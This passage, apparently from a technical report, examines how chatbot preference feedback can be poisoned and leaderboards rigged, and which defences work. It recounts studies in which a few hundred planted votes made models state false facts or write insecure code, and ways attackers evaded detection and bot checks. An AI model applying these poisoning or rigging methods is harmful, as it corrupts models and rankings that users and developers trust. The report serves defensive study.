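Suppose the company has checked 60 votes from an account and found 57 of them right. The account's estimated accuracy is 0.95, which gives its next vote a log-odds weight of 2.94. Its owner then lies in five votes about one product. Even if the company counts all five as errors, the estimate only falls to 57/65, or 0.88. The weight is then 1.96, almost five times that of an honest user with an accuracy of 0.6. The owner would have to lie 54 times, including the first five, before the estimate fell to 0.5.

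The order of a user's errors is more informative than their average accuracy. If a user is right 95% of the time, the chance that five particular votes are all wrong is about 3 in 10 million. But an honest user who moves to an unfamiliar subject can also make several errors in a row, as a cook might after switching from recipes to code. The company can detect such a run only if it can tell that the votes were wrong.

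An attacker who doesn't want to build up a record can open new accounts. If the company assumes an accuracy of 0.6 for accounts it knows nothing about, each has a weight of 0.41. Eight of them have a combined weight of 3.24, more than the 2.94 of a single user with an accuracy of 0.95. If they disagree with that user, the company would conclude that there is a 57% chance the eight accounts are right. The attacker would need four accounts if the company assumed an accuracy of 0.7, and 15 if it assumed 0.55.

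EM makes this worse if the accounts vote alike on many comparisons, because their agreement raises their estimated accuracy. The same thing happened with the three users who always chose the longer answer.

### False facts and insecure code

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026), a study from MIT, tested how much one person's votes could change a model. The researchers mostly used Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it with KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on single answers. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The other 1,800 came from an existing preference dataset and stood in for honest users' feedback.

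The researchers began with an attacker who could insert false answers directly into the training data, which ordinary users cannot do. After training, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of its answers to open questions. This shows that training on preferences can change what a model states as fact, as well as its style.

They then simulated an ordinary user, who could write prompts and vote, while the model wrote every answer. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's preferred answer.

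| What the attacker promoted | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | The model kept to its original answers |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | The model kept to its original answers |
| Code that skips a security check | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The false facts would seldom have reached anyone, because people mostly ask chatbots open questions, and the false facts stayed out of the model's answers to those even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 votes. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 votes, the model gave false answers to 16% of open questions. The result for code is more worrying, because 200 votes were enough to change what the model wrote on request. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to write something it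 already can than to teach it a fact that contradicts its earlier training.

Diluting the false votes did little to stop the attack. Even with only 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the false votes all push the model in the same direction, while honest votes on other subjects do little to counteract them. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so such a test wouldn't reveal the damage.

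*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) mentions a 2025 proof that misleading this kind of training may take many planted examples. The proof fits the results for open questions about facts better than it fits the result for code.

The training method also seems to matter. With DPO, the researchers report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions about the invented animal and 5% on open-ended ones. This is much weaker than the effect with KTO, though they call the two comparable. They tested only small open models and simulated the attacker's logs, so nobody outside the companies knows how well the attack would work against a commercial chatbot with its own filters.

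### Why overlap doesn't expose these votes

The attacker writes the prompts, so the company has no other users' votes on the answers to compare with the attacker's. The attacker can also use the same account to vote honestly on items that other users have judged, which earns the account a high accuracy estimate. The reliability model then applies that estimate to the false votes.

Methods that use the model as a reference have a related weakness. The model's predictions may be uncertain on material that was not in its training data, and RE-PO can then rely only on the account's own record.

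The company can create the missing overlap by asking reviewers to judge a random sample of the votes. The table shows the chance that the sample includes at least one false vote.

| Share of votes reviewed | Attacker casts 100 false votes | Attacker casts 5 false votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 5% |
| 3% | 95% | 14% |

The reviewer still has to recognise the vote as false, which is easy for an invented animal and harder for plausible news or working code with a security flaw. If the attacker has spread 100 votes over 100 accounts, each discovery exposes only one account, so the company would also have to search for similar prompts from other users. The 100 votes would stand out if they were about an animal that nobody else had mentioned, but not if they were on ordinary programming requests.

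### Votes on public chatbot rankings

Researchers have studied vote manipulation most closely in public rankings, where a high position can bring a developer publicity and funding. They simulated attacks using past votes, not on a live ranking. In January 2025, the Chatbot Arena team said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with the Chatbot Arena team on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The site hides models' names until after the vote, but their simulated attacker could tell with 95% accuracy whether the favoured model had written an answer. The attacker voted only when that model appeared. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) let the attacker vote on every pair. Votes between two other models also affect the favoured model's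 ranking, because the Bradley-Terry formula links all the scores. For example, a loss for a close rival helps the favoured model.

In November 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues) tested similar strategies on a smaller public dataset from the same site, by then called LMArena.

| Study | Votes in the dataset | Attacker's votes | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | 322 to 1,236 | Up one place within the top five |
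| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | 3,127 | From 5th to 1st |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | 381 | From 129th to 125th |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | Up about 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Under 2,000 | Up two or three places, for many models |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up as many as 20 places |

The first three rows understate the work involved. The attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to get 3,127 chances to vote for the favoured model. The figure of 10 places comes from an idealised test in which the attacker knew the name of every model. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to guess the names and didn't know how the site chose its pairs. Two versions of the strategy gained an average of five and three places in that test.

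Careless votes can also change a ranking. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of the votes in a dataset of 55,000 with random ones, and two of the three models they examined moved five places. When dishonest votes for a model made up 10% of the votes, the three models rose four, nine and seven places.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes in the ranking. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so an attacker might need around 100,000 to raise a model two or three places. Honest votes protect a ranking because they all affect the same few scores. Honest feedback gave much less protection in the MIT experiment, where most of it concerned subjects other than the attacker's target.

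Manipulation doesn't require false votes. In another simulation, Fleisig and colleagues added only genuine votes from past users, but chose them from a language in which the favoured model did well. Adding votes on Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. A reliability model would rate these voters as excellent judges, since they did prefer the better answer each time. The remedy is to control the mix of prompts, for example by weighting each group of prompts equally, rather than to look for bad users.

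### Detection by voting pattern

Huang and colleagues tested a way to find attackers from their votes. It calculates how probable an account's votes would be if an ordinary user had cast them:

T = −2 · (sum of log P(vote) over the account's votes)

A high T means an unusual record. The method simulates many honest users and flags an account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high. It could identify attackers who voted at random on pairs that didn't include the model they favoured. It failed when they followed the public ranking on those pairs, because those votes then looked ordinary. The operator could expose such attackers by publishing slightly altered scores and watching for accounts whose votes followed them, but this made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

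Min and colleagues applied the same kind of test to their own strategies. When the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. One version of the strategy was hard to detect even without those normal votes. A simpler check suspended accounts that gave the same response 100 times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from attackers who always abstained when the favoured model was absent, but an attacker can avoid it by varying those responses.

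They also tried judging votes instead of accounts, by discarding any vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning according to past results. The attacker still gained six or seven places. This filter also distorts honest results. If honest voters would prefer the weaker model in 25% of its comparisons with a stronger one, the filter deletes all of those wins, and the weaker model appears never to beat the stronger one.

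False alarms are a further problem for a service with many users. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts would flag 10,000 out of a million. If there were also 1,000 attackers and the test caught all of them, 91% of the flagged accounts would still be honest.

Low agreement with other people is poor evidence of dishonesty. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and no time limit. The students' agreement on aspects such as reasoning and style, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance. An attacker who votes on such questions is therefore hard to distinguish from an honest person with a different opinion.

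These tests would be even harder to apply to a chatbot company's ordinary feedback. The ranking site has data on how often people prefer one named model to another, so it can calculate how unlikely a vote is. A company has no such history for a new prompt and two new answers, and most of its users leave too few votes to form a pattern.

### Methods that assume an honest majority

Theorists have studied what an operator can achieve if some raters may do anything, including collude. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, look for unusual raters without using any known answers. They give each disputed item two penalty points, one for each side. In their simpler algorithm, the raters on each side split its point equally, so if nine choose A and one chooses B, each of the nine gets 1/9 of a point and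 the dissenter gets a full point. The raters with the highest average penalties are suspects. On five real datasets, removing up to ten raters raised the accuracy of the inferred answers by 9.8% on average.

A coordinated group can defeat the simpler algorithm by outnumbering honest voters on the items it attacks. The second algorithm assigns the full penalty point for each side of an item to one voter on that side, and spreads these penalties as evenly as possible. If a few accounts oppose honest voters on many items, the penalties for their side can only fall on those accounts, so their totals rise. Both algorithms need an honest majority, and neither penalizes anyone for an item with a single vote.

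Jagabathula and colleagues also prove a limit on a broad class of methods. If honest workers never make mistakes, k attackers can vote so that nobody can tell them from k honest workers. No method in this class can then do better than guessing on some items. Items with few honest judges are the most vulnerable.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes a method that splits raters into two groups using the rates at which pairs of them agree. Under the Dawid-Skene model, the agreement rates of honest raters follow a simple pattern, which colluding raters usually break. The method needs an honest majority or one trusted rater to tell which group is honest. In simulations with 60 raters, it detected colluders almost perfectly when they all gave the same wrong answers on a fixed set of items and correct answers elsewhere. But when colluders lied on only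 a small share of items and made ordinary mistakes on the rest, it put everyone in one group. This is the same kind of failure as with the account with 57 correct votes.

Even the successful test required a lot of overlap between raters. Each rater judged about 1,000 of 5,000 items, so a typical pair had about 200 in common.

### One trusted rater or a few trusted ratings

The algorithm from Ghosh and colleagues requires less prior knowledge. It needs the identity of one rater who is right more than half of the time, but not that rater's exact accuracy or their vote on every item. It finds the division of items into good and bad that best explains the raters' votes. The reverse division fits equally well, so the algorithm keeps whichever one agrees more with the trusted rater's votes.

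The method tolerates only a small share of colluding raters. Let n be the number of honest raters, a the number of attackers, and q the honest raters' average b_j², as before. The proved limit on the share of wrong answers then grows by

6a / (q · n)

With q = 0.3 and 1,000 honest raters, five attackers can add as much as 10 percentage points, and 50 make the guarantee worthless. These figures are for the worst case, so the real damage may be much smaller.

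Ghosh and colleagues also study accounts that vote well to gain trust and then lie about a single item. When the accuracies are well estimated, their argument bounds the chance of a wrong answer on that item by

exp( β · a − q · n / 2 )

where β is half the largest log-odds weight that the algorithm gives anyone. If nobody has an estimated accuracy above 0.95, β is at most 1.47. With q = 0.3, 100 honest votes and five attackers, the chance of error is below 0.1%. With three honest votes and one attacker, the bound is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. An item needs roughly ten honest votes for each trusted attacker before the bound starts to help.

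Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that an operator who personally rates a small number of items in a collection can identify high-quality items even if most raters are hostile. Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a large group with similar ratings. If at least 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The operator can use the trusted ratings to choose which group to believe.

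Some trusted ratings are essential when honest raters are a minority. Attackers could copy the whole pattern of honest ratings but shuffle which items get which ratings. The two groups would then look equally consistent, and only outside information could show which was honest.

The amount of work doesn't depend on how many raters there are. Let α be the share of reliable raters, β now the share of items the operator wants to select, and ε the loss in average quality that the operator accepts. If there are as many items as raters, it is enough, up to constant factors, to have

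ratings from each rater: 1 / (β · α³ · ε⁴)

ratings from the operator: log(1 / (α · β · ε)) / (β · ε²)

Suppose 20% of raters are reliable, and the operator wants to find the better half of the items with a loss of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants, the operator must supply about 900 ratings, and each rater must supply 2.5 million. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number required from each rater is probably higher than necessary. That number also grows with the ratio of items to raters, and in user feedback almost every vote concerns a new item.

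The theorem has other conditions that chatbot feedback doesn't meet:

- The operator assigns items to raters at random. Chatbot users choose their own prompts, so an attacker can cast every vote on a subject even if 99% of all users are honest.
- Reliable raters make independent errors. Users who share a bias toward long or flattering answers don't.
- Reliable raters roughly agree with the operator's ranking. On matters of taste, honest users may not, and the method could then treat a minority as hostile.

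A company could meet the first condition by sending a random sample of comparisons to a panel of reviewers, along with some that its own experts have judged. The theorem would then apply to the panel, but not to votes on comparisons the panel never saw.

### Making attacks more expensive

Detection is unreliable, so Huang and colleagues recommend raising the attacker's costs. If the attacker needs N actions and each account allows m of them, the total cost is

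(N / m, rounded up) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of preparation

Without defences, most of the attacker's cost is preparation, which Huang and colleagues estimated at $440. If a site allows 100 prompts per account and an account costs $1, submitting 206,000 prompts would take 2,060 accounts and add $2,060. If the site also refuses repeated prompts, the researchers estimate an extra $2.20 per prompt, or about $450,000 in total. This defence is weaker if the attacker can recognise a model's answers without preparation, for instance through a hidden watermark.

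The same defences protect training data much less. At ten votes per account, an attacker would need ten accounts to cast the 100 votes that affected the model in the MIT study, which would cost $10 at the same price. Even a limit of one vote per account would raise the cost only to $100.

A vote limit can also discard good feedback from the people whose reliability the company knows best. The company could instead use all of a person's votes to estimate reliability but train on only a few votes per topic. That would stop one account from adding hundreds of votes for the same claim to the training data, while a heavy user who asks about many topics would lose few votes.

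Limiting the influence of new accounts is harder to do fairly. If the company gave them no weight until they had cast 50 votes, the eight new accounts in the earlier example would have no influence. But few honest users ever cast that many votes, so the rule would also discard most honest feedback and train the model on the preferences of a few enthusiasts.

A softer rule would cap the combined weight of new accounts that vote alike on one subject. If the eight accounts counted as one, their weight would be 0.41 instead of 3.24. But the cap would also affect honest newcomers. When an update breaks a popular feature, thousands of people may complain for the first time on the same day, and the cap would sharply reduce the weight of their complaints when the company most needed to hear them.

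In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate limits on an attacker's influence over averages and simple classifiers. These limits hold even if the attacker watches the training and adapts to it. For example, suppose a company keeps a running average of ratings between 0 and 1, and 1% of them come from an attacker. In the long run, the attacker can shift the expected average by at most 0.01, whatever the order of the ratings. They leave more complex learning systems, such as language models, to future work.

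### Identity, privacy and newcomers

Requiring users to sign in makes extra accounts more expensive, especially if each account needs a phone number. Many honest users already have a number, so they pay nothing, but the rule excludes people who don't have one or won't share it. Huang and colleagues warn that those who stay may ask different questions once they no longer feel anonymous. That would change the feedback even if every user were honest.

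Tests meant to tell people from programs require less personal information, but a determined attacker can pass them. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit 100 votes to Chatbot Arena despite two commercial bot checks. They voted for a tie each time to avoid affecting the ranking. An attacker can also evade limits based on IP addresses by switching addresses, and these limits can block honest people who share one.

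Proof of personhood goes further by having an issuer check that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, for example with an identity document or an eye scan. The issuer then gives them a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, the person can show a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. This would stop one person from posing as a hundred, but not from paying a hundred people to vote, and it wouldn't affect someone who lies selectively from a single account. The issuer may also have to keep sensitive data to recognise repeat applicants. Many people would probably not give feedback if they had to register this way first.

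Any per-person limit requires the company to link each person's votes, at least for a while. A company that removes user IDs before training could apply its limits first, attach a weight to each vote and then delete the ID. This protects privacy better than a permanent record, but if the company later discovers that an account was dishonest, it can no longer find and remove that account's earlier votes.

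## Using the estimates in training and checking that they help

Once a company has an estimate of each user's reliability, it has to decide how a doubtful vote should affect training. It also has to check that using the estimates works better than treating all users equally.

### Dropping, scaling, softening and reversing votes

As in RE-PO, let m be the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer the user chose. Ordinary training adds a loss of −log m for each vote. The table shows how the company could change this loss for a user with an accuracy p_j of 0.75, which gives a b_j of 0.5. The last three columns show how strongly one vote pulls the scores towards the chosen answer. A negative number means the vote pushes the scores away from that answer.

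| Treatment | Loss for one vote | Pull if m = 0.1 | Pull if m = 0.5 | Pull if m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −log m | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drop the user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale the loss | −b_j · log m | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Soften the label | −[ p_j · log m + (1 − p_j) · log(1 − m) ] | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Model the error | −log[ p_j · m + (1 − p_j) · (1 − m) ] | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
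| Reverse the vote | −log(1 − m) | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.90 |

Dropping users works with any training method and suits accounts that click at random, like the careless simulated users that Cai and Li's filter removed. On a rare topic, though, it may remove the only votes the company has.

Scaling keeps those votes but makes the model learn from them more slowly. Each vote still pulls the model toward the user's choice until m reaches 1, so a model trained on the same vote often enough still converges to full agreement with it. Scaling therefore works best when trusted users' votes on similar answers can outweigh the doubtful vote.

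Softening stops the model from becoming too certain, because the pull falls to zero when m reaches 0.75. But when there are many votes on similar comparisons, softening counts the same errors twice. If users with 75% accuracy compare A with a worse answer, A gets 75% of the votes, and ordinary training settles at 0.75. Softening each vote lowers the result to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

Modelling the error avoids this. The formula in the logarithm is the probability that a user with accuracy p_j casts this vote, so the model can become confident in A while still predicting that a quarter of the votes will go against A. RE-PO has the same effect, but with both methods, if the model is confident and wrong, a vote that disagrees with it has little influence on training.

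Reversing a user's votes makes sense only if the user is wrong more than half of the time for a known reason, such as confusing the two buttons. Softening also reverses a vote if p_j is below 0.5. A low estimate can come from a minority taste or bad luck, so it is safer to treat estimates below 0.5 as 0.5 until experts have checked some of the user's votes.

### Cleaner votes or more votes

Suppose the company wants to learn which of two kinds of answer is better, and the two are close in quality. If it counts n votes equally, the votes provide about as much information as n · (average b)² votes from perfect judges. If it weights each vote by the user's b_j, the number of equivalent perfect votes is about the sum of b_j². The table applies these formulas to two invented crowds.

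| 1,000 votes | Equal weights | Weaker group dropped | Weighted by b_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 with 90% accuracy, 400 with 55% | 270 | 384 | 388 |
| 600 with 80% accuracy, 400 with 65% | 230 | 216 | 252 |

In the first crowd, dropping the weaker group works nearly as well as weighting. In the second, it does harm because the weaker users still know something. When all remaining votes count equally, dropping a small group helps only if its b is less than half of the others' average. If the others are right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy must be below 65%.

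Weighting also depends on good estimates. If the company mistakenly gave each of the two groups in the second crowd the other's weight, the votes would be worth only 164, far fewer than with equal weights.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, report a case in which training on far fewer votes worked better. A small language model served as an unreliable judge of a larger model's answers to maths problems. One round of DPO on all the judge's votes gave an accuracy of 32%, while using only the 15% of votes the judge was most confident in gave 36%. This method selects votes by the judge's confidence rather than its past accuracy, and a thumbs button doesn't record confidence.

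### How RGPO uses the estimates

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* presents RGPO, a method that combines selection and scaling. The researchers tested it on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of judgments from paid annotators.

RGPO first fits the Dawid-Skene model with three possible right answers: A, B and a tie. It discards comparisons for which a tie is the most probable answer and keeps the more probable winner in the rest. Each annotator's reliability is the average of the three chances of being right:

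p_j = ( π_j(A, A) + π_j(tie, tie) + π_j(B, B) ) / 3

The second step gives each remaining comparison a weight. Let P be the share of reliability that voted for A, leaving out annotators who voted for a tie. Then

s = 1 + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂(1 − P)

weight = ( tanh(s/λ) + 1 ) / 2

and the DPO loss for the comparison is multiplied by this weight. The quantity s is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when reliability is evenly split. With the default λ = 1, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous comparison and 0.50 for an even split, so an evenly split comparison keeps more than half of the influence of a unanimous one.

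Reliability has little effect on this weight. If three of four equally reliable annotators choose A, the weight is 0.59. If those three have reliabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 and the dissenter has 0.5, the weight rises only to 0.64.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. Before this training, Llama's win rate was 30.3% and Qwen's was 49.1%.

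| Model and method | MultiPref, plain | MultiPref, RGPO | HelpSteer2, plain | HelpSteer2, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| Llama, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen, DPO | 50.8% | 52.0% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen, SimPO | 73.1% | 80.1% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen, IPO | 54.6% | 55.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

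RGPO improved all 12 combinations on this measure. The biggest gains came with SimPO, partly because plain SimPO did so badly on HelpSteer2. Every version of Qwen trained on that dataset scored below the untrained model, so RGPO only made the drop smaller. Qwen's results were better on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, where DPO with RGPO scored 76.9% and the untrained model scored 74.4%.

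The smaller gains are uncertain because the researchers list only one random seed and the results vary irregularly with λ. For example, Llama's win rate with DPO on MultiPref was 36.1% at λ = 0.5, 38.3% at 1, 36.4% at 2.5 and 39.1% at 3, a range as large as the gain over plain DPO.

### How much comes from discarding disputed pairs

To find out which parts of RGPO helped, the researchers removed one at a time and trained Llama on MultiPref without it. They also tried discarding judgments that annotators said they were unsure of or had guessed.

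| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Consistency weight without reliability estimation | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimation without consistency weight | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Unsure judgments discarded | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The consistency weight brought no clear gain by itself. Most of the improvement came from the first step, which chooses the winners and discards ties. A simple vote count labelled 12% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, whereas RGPO labelled 29%, so RGPO trained on 7,424 comparisons instead of 9,177. On HelpSteer2, the share of ties rose from 12% to 32%.

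RGPO's gain could come from knowing which annotators to trust or from having fewer disputed comparisons. The test that removed unsure judgments doesn't settle this, because it removed only 4% of individual judgments, while RGPO removed 19% of comparisons. Still, removing those judgments produced about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. A fairer test would use vote counts alone, without a reliability model, to choose the 1,753 most disputed comparisons and discard them.

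Dataset builders already do something similar. For each comparison, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) keeps the three judgments that agree most, and discards the comparison if even those differ widely. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) picks out comparisons in which annotators chose different winners, and leaves out those with only ties or slight preferences. Either rule could serve as the missing test.

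The public HelpSteer2 data doesn't identify the annotators, so RGPO used the position of each judgment in the list instead, as if one person had made every first judgment and another every second one. But Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that about 1,000 people took part, with three judging each item at first and two more joining only if those three strongly disagreed. Only 2,467 samples have at least four judgments, according to *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025).

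If the list follows the order of recruitment, a fourth or fifth position mostly indicates that the item was disputed. A low reliability estimate for that position then reflects the difficulty of the items rather than any annotator's skill. RGPO still brought gains on HelpSteer2, so a method can improve training without learning who the good judges are. The researchers found different patterns of scores across positions and argue that positions capture real differences in how people judged, but the way the extra annotators joined could also produce such patterns.

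The scores on MultiPref have a different problem. They averaged 0.65, but some annotators scored below 0.4, mainly because they had judged very few comparisons. If someone judges three comparisons and chooses A each time, when A is right twice and B once, their estimated chance of being right is 1 when A is right and 0 when B is right, with no evidence about ties. If the missing value counts as 0, their reliability is the average of the three values, 0.33, although they were right two times out of three. Even an annotator who always chooses correctly between A and B can't score above 0.67 if they never vote for a tie.

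Few of MultiPref's annotators had so little data, but most end users would. Shrinking these users' scores towards the average would keep them reasonable. A company that dropped users based on their raw scores would mostly drop newcomers.

### Fine-tuning with annotators of unequal skill

RGPO needs several votes on each comparison. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead estimate annotators' reliability while training the language model, which works even with one label per item. Their formula is like Cai and Li's, with an attentiveness η_j for each annotator, but it uses the model's prediction in place of the win rate and allows K possible labels:

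P(annotator j gives label y) = η_j · P_model(y) + (1 − η_j) / K

Training adjusts the model and every η_j together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. With two options, the loss is in the "model the error" row above.

The researchers tested REALM on labels from real crowdworkers, who classified comments, film reviews and other short texts. The table shows the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model on test items with known answers.

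| Dataset | Options | One label per item, ordinary | One label per item, REALM | All labels, Dawid-Skene first | All labels, REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 2 | 84.7% | 92.4% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| WikiToxicity | 3 | 63.7% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| SentPolarity | 2 | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| GoEmotions | 7 | 62.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

The gains with one label per item are encouraging for user feedback, where two users rarely rate the same item. But the researchers used the known answers to select the best and worst workers from each dataset, so skill varied much more than in an ordinary crowd. GoEmotions, whose trained raters were about equally good, showed almost no gain. Sorting texts into fixed categories is also easier to model than comparing two long answers.

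Estimating η_j is hardest with two options, as in a side-by-side vote. In a simulation with two-option questions, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10% of the time. REALM gave the first annotator an η_j of 0.28, although the formula implies 0.8. Ordinary training of the largest model still gave only 26% accuracy, well below guessing, while REALM reached 76%. REALM ignored the two bad annotators rather than reversing their answers, because η_j can't be negative.

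REALM probably avoided the reversed solution because the language model already tended to favour the right answers. In a separate test with a smaller model and nine such annotators out of ten, its accuracy fell to 44%. The method would therefore protect a company least on subjects its model doesn't know.

### Raters whose votes should count in reverse

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, present TriTrust, which can learn from people who consistently choose the worse option. It gives each rater a trust value τ_j between −1 and 1, and scales the largest to 1 in size. Its reward model minimises

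−v_j · log σ( τ_j · (R_chosen − R_rejected) ), where v_j = |τ_j| / (average of |τ|)

A negative τ_j reverses a rater's vote, as a negative β_j does in the Boltzmann-rational model. A rater whose trust τ_j is near zero has very little influence, because τ_j appears in both the formula and the weight v_j.

The tests used simulated raters and movement or robot tasks, not language models. Each rater judged different pairs, as chatbot users do, and the shared reward model linked their votes. In a robot task with three reliable raters and one who always gave the opposite answer, training with TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, while training with equal weights hardly ever succeeded.

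TriTrust starts with equal trust in every rater and a reward of zero for everything, so the majority determines the direction of the reward it learns and which raters it treats as reversed. It found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one reversed, but in none of the runs with one reliable rater and three reversed. When the reward model started from large random values instead, only 36% of the runs with a reliable majority succeeded.

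In another simulation, a rater who reversed only a quarter or half of their votes ended up with trust near zero or slightly positive. A user who lies about one product would therefore keep some influence.

Reversal is also risky when people cast few votes. If the company reversed the votes of everyone with a record below 50%, an honest user with 60% accuracy who had cast ten votes would have a 17% chance of having their votes wrongly reversed. TriTrust's raters each cast far more than ten votes.

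### Using votes to repair training answers

All the methods so far use votes to move a model towards some answers and away from others. Ye and colleagues found that when the judges are weak, it can be better to use votes to improve the example answers that the model learned from in the first place. Their method, iterative label refinement, repeats these steps:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train a model on each.
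2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the old one.
4. Replace old answers that lost, up to a limit such as 15% of the data.
5. Train a fresh model on the revised examples.

Suppose the new answer corrects an error on 10% of prompts and introduces one on another 10%. A judge who is right 60% of the time accepts corrections on 6% of prompts and new errors on 4%, so the share of correct examples rises by 2 percentage points. Replacing answers without the judge's check made the models worse.

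In the experiments with maths problems, a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. After four rounds, the larger model's accuracy was 37.9% with refinement and 34.1% with DPO. Two versions of DPO designed for noisy votes scored 35.3% and 33.9%. Both versions assume that errors are random, but a weak judge keeps making the same kinds of mistake.

Ye and colleagues suggest that a model trained with DPO can't unlearn the errors in the original examples if training keeps it close to its starting point, but starts to exploit the judge's errors if training lets it move further. Refinement avoids this by retraining from scratch.

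The researchers repeated the comparison with paid workers, who had one to two minutes to write each example answer and up to a minute to compare two answers. Refinement again beat DPO over two rounds. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which may behave differently.

A chatbot company could ask users to choose between a stored example answer and a new one, and give more weight to the choices of users it trusts. No one has tested this with end users, and mistakes that users share would still get into the stored examples.

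### An audit with expert labels

Whichever method it chooses, the company needs a check that doesn't depend on the votes or the fitted model. It can have experts label a random sample of comparisons without seeing how anyone voted. It must not use these labels to fit the reliabilities.

The company should first check whether the estimates match users' actual accuracy. It can sort users into bands by estimated accuracy and have experts label a random sample of votes from each. At 75 votes per band, again for a standard error of about 5 percentage points, five bands require 375 expert labels. For example, users with an estimate of 0.6 might be right 74% of the time, and those with an estimate of 0.9 might be right 80% of the time. The estimates would rank the two groups correctly, but log-odds weights based on them would count the second group's votes more than five times as heavily as the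 first's, when 1.3 times would be right.

The next step is to test whether the estimates improve the training data or the trained model. Comparing four versions would help separate the causes of any gain.

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| All votes have equal weight | Baseline |
| Equal weights, without the most disputed comparisons | Measures the gain from discarding disputes |
| Reliability method with shuffled user identities | Measures what the method achieves without knowing who voted |
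| Reliability method with real identities | Measures the full gain |

The second version should discard as many comparisons as the full method does. For the third, the company can shuffle user identities among the votes on each comparison, which keeps the votes the same but means that no user's record reflects a single person's judgment. When each comparison has only one vote, the company can shuffle identities among votes on the same topic. If the shuffled version does as well as the version with the real identities, the gain doesn't come from knowing which users are reliable. This would be a useful test of RGPO on HelpSteer2.

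The company can compare the inferred answers before training anything. Suppose experts label 500 comparisons that each have several votes. Weighting the users corrects 50 answers that equal weights got wrong, and spoils 30 that equal weights got right. The gain is (50 − 30)/500, or 4 percentage points. If weighting made no difference, corrections and spoiled answers would be equally likely, so

z = (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) ≈ 2.2

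If weighting had no effect, a z this far from zero would occur about 2.5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that weighting helps, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 points.

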